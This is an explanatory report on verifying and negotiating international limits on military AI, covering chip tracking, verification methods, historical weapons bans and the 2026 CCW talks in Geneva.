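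The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions provide for inquiries into suspected violations, and a network of civil society groups publishes its own findings. Gubrud and Altmann think that inspections, records and investigations together would be enough to verify a ban on autonomous weapons used against people or other non-strategic targets. They accept that states might need stronger measures for weapons that could threaten a country's nuclear forces.

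An investigation depends heavily on the attacker's cooperation. After the Minab strike, fragments were enough to identify the missile, but the US government did not answer the UN mission's letters. Fragments of a drone might show that it carried image-recognition software, but probably not whether an operator had approved the target. A treaty could make refusing to hand over records a violation in itself.

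### Chips and large training runs

Verifying limits on training the most capable AI models is a different problem from verifying a ban on a weapon. A company trains such a model over months on thousands of chips in a building that uses as much electricity as a town, whereas a drone that recognises vehicles needs only a small model and a cheap processor. Inspectors could account for every advanced chip in a country without learning anything about its drones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accordingly concentrates on general-purpose AI and treats autonomous weapons as a separate subject for agreements. It also assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars to evade the rules.

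*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks. Inspectors must track new chips as factories make them, find existing chips that a country has hidden, and make sure nobody misuses the chips in monitored buildings.

Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML builds all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. Preventing misuse in a monitored building is also manageable, since inspectors could have the power cut as a last resort.

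The main weakness in verifying limits on military AI is that chips can be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch identified the buildings that house only 15% of the 20.2 million, though it looked only for large sites. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

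If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, a site of that size, with 10,000 chips, performs 4 × 10¹⁸. It would need about a month to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal to raise that threshold tenfold, which the same site would need most of a year to reach. A treaty that limits only the largest training runs is therefore much easier to verify than one that also covers medium-sized ones.

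*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes moving nearly all AI chips into monitored buildings. According to the paper, this should be straightforward for large data centres, because intelligence agencies probably know where they are. Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to do so in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

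| Method | What it observes | Main weakness | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | A log of what the chip has computed | A country may not trust chips that its rival designed | No |
| Taps on the network | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware | No |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | Owners might disguise the work | No |
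| Whistleblowers | What employees know | Depends on how loyal the participants are | Mostly |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well | Mostly |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and private communications | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Yes |

Using several verification methods together would make cheating much harder than using any one alone. If three methods each have a 50% chance of missing a violation, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5%. But a government that expected inspections might well prepare against all three at once, so the chance of missing the violation could be much higher.

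*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the problem of trust by proposing a way to record the data that enters and leaves a cluster, so that inspectors can check it later. Inspectors would still need other tools to establish whether the cluster's work was permitted. According to Ansari, software that recognises AI training from power and network use has reached 95% accuracy, but in tests where nobody was trying to fool it.

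Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least developed. Meters built into chips might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Even if work had started in April 2026, when Ansari published these estimates, such chips would become common only between late 2031 and 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would remove the bottleneck that makes tracking possible. Ansari also argues that the meters only have to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than prevent it.

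Progress in algorithms weakens any fixed limit on computing. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given result on an image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a country could stay within the limit and, after three years, achieve a result that would originally have required sixteen times as much computing. Governments could respond by restricting research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, including searches for covert projects and monitoring of declared organisations. Checking research would be harder than counting chips, because researchers can develop useful ideas without a factory and take them to another country.

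### The cost of disclosure

Better monitoring may not make an agreement easier to reach. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an analysis for the website War on the Rocks, considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare every AI training run above a certain size. Neither would have to stop training, and each would get only some warning of what the other was doing.

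Inspectors would have to check chip inventories, network traffic and how busy each data centre was. They could also learn from this data how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do secret work. Even a series of simple confirmations might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if the other side combined them with satellite images and hiring records. AI makes such inferences easier, and governments would have to assume that future models could extract still more from stored data.

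Daley describes a feedback loop in which fear of spying leads a country to restrict access, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. In early 1963, for example, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The number depended on how much doubt each government would accept, so science alone could not settle it. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

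Others expect technology to ease the trade-off. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, argue for "assurance technologies", which produce evidence of compliance that a country cannot fake. They start from a remark by Vice President JD Vance, who said he did not know whether the United States would pause AI development if it became too dangerous, because China might not pause too. Inspectors cannot confirm a pause by visiting a data centre, because a finished computation leaves no trace comparable to enriched uranium.

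One proposal is to add a secure processor that monitors what goes into and out of an AI chip. It would block forbidden work, such as a training run above the agreed limit, without reporting the details to anyone. If someone tampered with the processor, the chip would stop working. Changing the rules would require the approval of several parties, and the design would be public so that each could examine it. Cryptography could also let a country prove that it had followed a rule without revealing anything else, but such proofs still take too much computing for most AI work.

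This directly addresses Coe and Vaynman's problem, because it would raise the chance of detection without opening a base or laboratory to foreigners. Daley's worry about repeated confirmations applies less to a chip that only blocks forbidden work, but armed forces would probably object to the blocking itself. The Pentagon, which feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, would be very unlikely to run its planning software on chips whose rules China had helped to write. Civilian data centres are a more realistic starting point, although a country could then move forbidden work to its military ones.

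Daley wants engineers to measure how much sensitive information each verification method reveals before governments negotiate over it, and wants the inspected country to be able to see what inspectors collected and kept. He points out that an international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that negotiators later used for the nuclear test ban treaty, but AI is changing too fast to allow that much time. Checks also have to work during training, because a country that learns of a forbidden model after its rival has copied it is too late to prevent anything.

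### Targeting software

Neither kind of verification covers decision-support systems such as Lavender and Maven. These systems do not fire weapons, so a glass box on a weapon would not record how officers used them. They may also run in ordinary data centres on models far below any limit on training. A rival could verify that a missile's operator gave the order to fire without learning that the operator had spent 20 seconds reviewing a name supplied by software.

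An army could keep similar sealed records of each recommendation, the evidence behind it and the time an officer spent reviewing it. But those records would also contain suspects' names and clues to how the army found them. This makes the trade-off between transparency and security severe, and a government at war would not show such files to its enemy even a year later.

It could show them to its own courts, legislators or inspectors with security clearance, who could check whether officers had followed the rules. Nothing would be revealed to a rival, and the hashes would stop the army from editing the files first. This would do little to reassure the other side in a war, but it could still protect civilians if the government let its inspectors publish what they found. The Pentagon has not yet published the findings of its review of the Minab strike.

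## What limits rivals have agreed to and kept

Whether rivals keep a limit on weapons depends on more than verification. States have kept some limits without any inspectors. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions do not require formal inspections, and in the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union used their own satellites to check each other's missile numbers. Other limits collapsed soon after a war began, even though everyone could see the violations.

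### Why some limits last

Lamberth and Scharre argue that the success of past limits depended on whether states wanted them and could make them work. States weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", which covers needless suffering, indiscriminate killing and the danger of upsetting the political order or the balance between rivals. Whether a limit can work depends on how clear it is, whether armed forces can obey it in practice, whether others can verify compliance, and how many states have to take part.

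Whether rivals agree to limit a weapon and keep to the limit depends most on its military value. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but the states that have them will not give them up. Most successful bans cover weapons that armies can do without. Gas is a partial exception, according to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a longer version of the same study. Even the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which slows them and spoils their aim, yet most states have stopped using it.

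Vague or partial rules are easier to evade. Before the First World War, European governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas. At Ypres in 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the ban did not cover. Rules that soldiers can break by accident are fragile. Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, until German crews strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the Blitz followed.

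Fear of retaliation in kind is the main reason states keep to a limit during a war. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. They conclude that whether a limit is legally binding makes little difference. Governments broke binding rules on gas, while an informal arrangement on missile exports has had some success. Morrow found, though, that democracies are somewhat more likely to keep a treaty after an enemy has broken it, because of pressure from their own institutions. That supports Dodge and Hochberg's complaint that a treaty would restrain the United States more than China.

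These factors explain old cases better than they predict new ones. For example, nobody knew in 1914 that gas would be of limited use.

### Four older limits

The table applies the factors to four cases. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Factor | Blinding lasers (1995) | Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Submarine attacks on merchant ships (1907–1936) | Biological weapons (1972) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
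| Military value | Low | Moderate, but high for a country that fears invasion | Very high | Low for most armies |
| Perceived horror | High | High | High | Very high |
| Clarity | Good | Very good | Good, but attacks remain legal under conditions | Good, though defensive research is legal |
| Ease of obeying | Easy | Easy in peacetime | Very hard | Easy |
| Ease of checking | Moderate | Moderate, since mines leave evidence | Easy | Very hard |
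| States needed | Few | Many | A few naval powers | Many |
| Result | Kept so far | Mostly kept, but five states have left | Collapsed in both world wars | No large-scale use in war, but a huge secret programme |

Campaigners often cite the pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and sets no limit on power, so better lasers have not made it obsolete. Armies gave up very little by accepting it, because they may still use "dazzlers", which blind an enemy temporarily and achieve much the same thing in battle. They have no comparable substitute for a drone that can find its own target when its radio is jammed.

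Mines were harder to limit because armies already relied on them. Talks in the CCW produced only restrictions in 1996, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban elsewhere, and 122 states signed the resulting treaty in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined. Members nevertheless destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and no member withdrew for a quarter of a century.

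In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and by late February 2026 all five were out. All five border Russia, which has laid mines across Ukraine. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no clause on suspension and bars withdrawal during a war.

Lamberth and Scharre, writing before these withdrawals, attributed the mine ban's success partly to its simplicity. The ban is still just as simple, but its members' view of the danger has changed. A treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia refused to join would face the same pressure from the same countries from the start.

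The rule that submarines must surface before attacking merchant ships failed in the First World War because crews could not obey it and survive. Governments restated the rule in 1930 and 1936 without solving that problem. Germany broke it again in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor. A rule that every armed drone must keep its radio link could fail in the same way, because a unit under heavy jamming would have to choose between obeying the rule and defending itself.

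The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and after joining it the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Yet no state has used biological weapons on a large scale in war since the convention took effect. A ban can therefore keep states from using a weapon even if they still build it. Governments might similarly refrain from using forbidden targeting software while keeping a copy ready.

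### How AI weapons compare

Lamberth and Scharre consider a ban on all military AI unworkable but think states might limit particular uses. The same factors give very different results for four of those uses.

| Factor | Automatic nuclear launch | Weapons whose users cannot predict them | Autonomous weapons aimed at people | Autonomous weapons aimed at vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low for most nuclear states | Low | High under jamming | Very high |
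| Perceived horror | Very high | High | High | Moderate |
| Clarity | Good | Poor | Fairly good | Poor |
| Ease of obeying | Easy | Easy | Hard at the front | Very hard at the front |
| Ease of checking | Very hard | Very hard | Hard | Hard |
| States needed | Nine | Many | Many | Many |

A limit on automatic nuclear launch looks most like the laser ban, although outsiders could not check whether states complied. A ban on unpredictable weapons would require armies to give up just as little, but it is harder to define. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people resembles the mine ban, but it is harder to achieve because the fighting in Ukraine has already made these weapons more valuable. A ban on autonomous weapons that target vehicles is the least likely to succeed, and even the ICRC wants only to restrict them.

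Accidents would be a problem for any ban on targeting people. A drone built to attack trucks may mistake a group of soldiers for a truck, and the other side could not tell a software error from cheating. If the other side retaliated in kind, the ban could collapse as the restraint on bombing cities did in 1940.

### From the first talks to the General Assembly

The CCW's members began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014, and a formal group of experts first met in 2017. At a meeting of 82 countries in 2018, most of those present proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots, but they could not start without the agreement of the rest. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking negotiations at the CCW's five-yearly review conference in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2022) blamed the forum itself,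 because its members had no common purpose, needed consensus, set no deadlines and at times threatened to shut others out.

In 2023 the CCW's parties told the expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and gave it until 2026. Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5 in 2023, and later ones by 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025. Stop Killer Robots (2024) complained that opponents had weakened the 2024 text so that formal work on an agreement stayed in the CCW. The Assembly still held its own talks in New York in May 2025, where Guterres and the ICRC's president repeated their call for a treaty by 2026 (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

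### Declarations and summits

In February 2023 the United States launched a voluntary alternative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which sets out principles for a government's own armed forces. Signatories say they will test systems throughout their life, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version, published in November 2023, left this out.

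The declaration has no inspections and doesn't ban any weapon. It could still help armed forces that want to improve their testing and have no model to copy. Its more serious weakness is that most of the states that joined were US allies, not the states Washington feared.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, which at first included China.

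- At The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action. The hosts had not invited Russia.
- In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which asked states to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The United States signed and China did not.
- In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles. Neither the United States nor China was among them.

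China stopped endorsing the summit texts when they became more specific, and the United States later stopped after its government changed. Neither country would have faced a penalty for breaking the principles, so the burden of complying is unlikely to explain why they refused. They may have wanted to avoid a promise that critics could quote back at them.

### The United States and China on nuclear weapons

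American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons that November, when they met in Lima, Peru.

Both governments published the statement, which makes it the clearest limit on military AI that the two rivals have accepted together. It has no definitions and no way to check compliance. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the software that warns of an incoming attack, although a false warning could lead a president towards the wrong decision.

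The main step since then has been the September 2026 agreement on a channel for AI incidents, which does not limit any weapon. No talks between the two on restricting autonomous weapons have become public.

### The vote in October and the count in November

The expert group finished its work on 4 September 2026 and adopted its report by consensus. Reuters had reported that day that objections from the US and Russia might prevent any agreement (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The report still uses the word "identify" to define an autonomous weapon, which campaigners had feared would narrow the definition. The definition excludes weapons for which the person planning the attack sets the specific target and time. Besides the limits already in the draft, the report recommends steps to counter automation bias. As the ICRC pointed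 out, it still contains no agreed prohibitions beyond existing law.

On 29 October, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons that urged the CCW's members to move on to negotiations, with five against and nine abstaining, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the same number in favour. The vote took place in the First Committee, and the full General Assembly votes on the committee's resolutions afterwards.

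The other figure, 98 states in Geneva in November, is Stop Killer Robots' own count from halfway through the conference, published as *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously as states "supporting or open to negotiating" a binding agreement. The conference worked by consensus rather than by vote, so there is no official tally to compare the count with.

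The UN has 193 members and the CCW only 128, and voting for a resolution commits a government to less than endorsing a treaty does. The drop from 163 to 98 within three weeks therefore does not mean that support collapsed. The number of states ready to move to negotiations may matter more. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in September that there were 76, including 70 parties to the CCW.

### What Geneva decided

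Russia held up the review conference when it opened on 16 November, in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure. Governments arrived with very different ideas of what the expert group should do next.

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
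|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| **Decision** | **An instrument of undecided legal status** | **2028** | **10 days a year** |

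*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night of the talks. A clear majority had backed a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning, the group was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" under the draft text. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

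The group has two years to draw up an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is to set out how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement that law. The group must also consider whether the law needs developing. In 2028 it will report to the CCW's members and recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. Its first session starts on 1 March 2027.

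Løvold, who wants a treaty, concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. That is truer of Russia than of the United States, which had asked for a non-binding document and five years to write it and got neither. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", which is generous. The expert group can now draft a text, whereas its last mandate covered only the elements of one. But the 2021 mandate had already told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), and any party can still block the report in 2028.

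### Where the governments stand

The United States argued in a paper of 4 November that a non-binding text would be easier to update as technology changes and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It voted for the General Assembly's first resolution in 2023 and against the one in October 2026.

Russia also voted against. It argues that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Besides making this argument, it has used procedural tactics, which the consensus rule makes effective.

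China abstained in October. It can support a ban in principle because it defines the weapons so narrowly, and it has let Russia and the United States take the blame for the weak outcome in Geneva.

Peru called for a ban in the 2010s and, like most of Latin America, supports a binding treaty. These governments are more likely to face such weapons than to build them.

European states differ in emphasis. Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted a protocol within a year. France and Germany have promoted a two-part approach that would ban weapons unable to comply with the law of war and regulate the rest. The countries nearest Russia have the most reason to hesitate, as they have over limits on mines.

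### Consensus in Geneva

Keeping the talks in the CCW means that every major military power takes part. Any text that emerges in 2028 will have the consent of the United States, Russia and China, or at least no formal objection from them, so defence ministries will find it hard to dismiss.

The drawback is that every party has a veto. If each of the 128 parties were independently 99% likely to accept a given text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. In practice, a few governments do most of the blocking, and their objections are predictable. The text will therefore probably restate existing law and add good practice on testing and training.

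Russia's veto is especially hard to defend because a CCW protocol binds only the states that choose to join it. By May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined its protocol on blinding lasers. Russia could allow a protocol on autonomous weapons and then stay out of it. By blocking negotiations, it stops other countries from using the convention to bind themselves.

The majority route under Article 8 might avoid this. It needs 65 parties, so the 70 that Human Rights Watch counted would be enough if they all backed it. But the same article requires states to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could attend the conference and insist on consensus again.

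### A treaty outside Geneva

Willing states could instead negotiate on their own, as they did on mines, or ask the UN General Assembly to convene talks, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. They could work quickly, decide by majority, and include a ban on weapons that target people. Such a treaty might also influence countries that don't join. The United States never joined the mine ban but used almost no anti-personnel mines after 1991, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

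A ban may leave out the states that matter most. No nuclear-armed state, for example, has joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. CNAS quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's point that a ban is hard to call successful if the states that make or use the weapon have not joined. 日本時事新聞 argues that Japan would accept the limits while China, Russia and North Korea kept their weapons, so its neighbours would be no less dangerous.

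Stigma might also work less well against autonomous weapons than it did against mines. A mine found in a field proves that somebody laid it, and photographs of injured children showed the public the harm mines do. The wreck of a drone rarely proves that it was operating autonomously, so a government outside the treaty could deny having used an autonomous weapon.

### A deal among the major powers

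A narrow agreement needs only a few signatures. The Cold War missile treaties had far more complicated rules than the mine ban, and Lamberth and Scharre argue that they succeeded partly because only two parties had to agree and the limits applied to building weapons in peacetime. The United States, Russia and China could begin by expanding the Lima statement to cover early-warning software, or by agreeing on rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft that meet at sea.

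Like similar measures, it would mostly protect the major powers from each other, and the countries most likely to suffer from the weapons would have no say. Such deals also depend on relations between a few leaders. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

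Governments can take more than one route. They agreed on weak rules for mines in the CCW in 1996 and a ban outside it the next year. When the five countries on Russia's border left the ban, the weaker rules still limited where and how they may lay mines. A modest text from Geneva in 2028 could likewise set limits for states that refuse to join a stronger treaty or later leave one.
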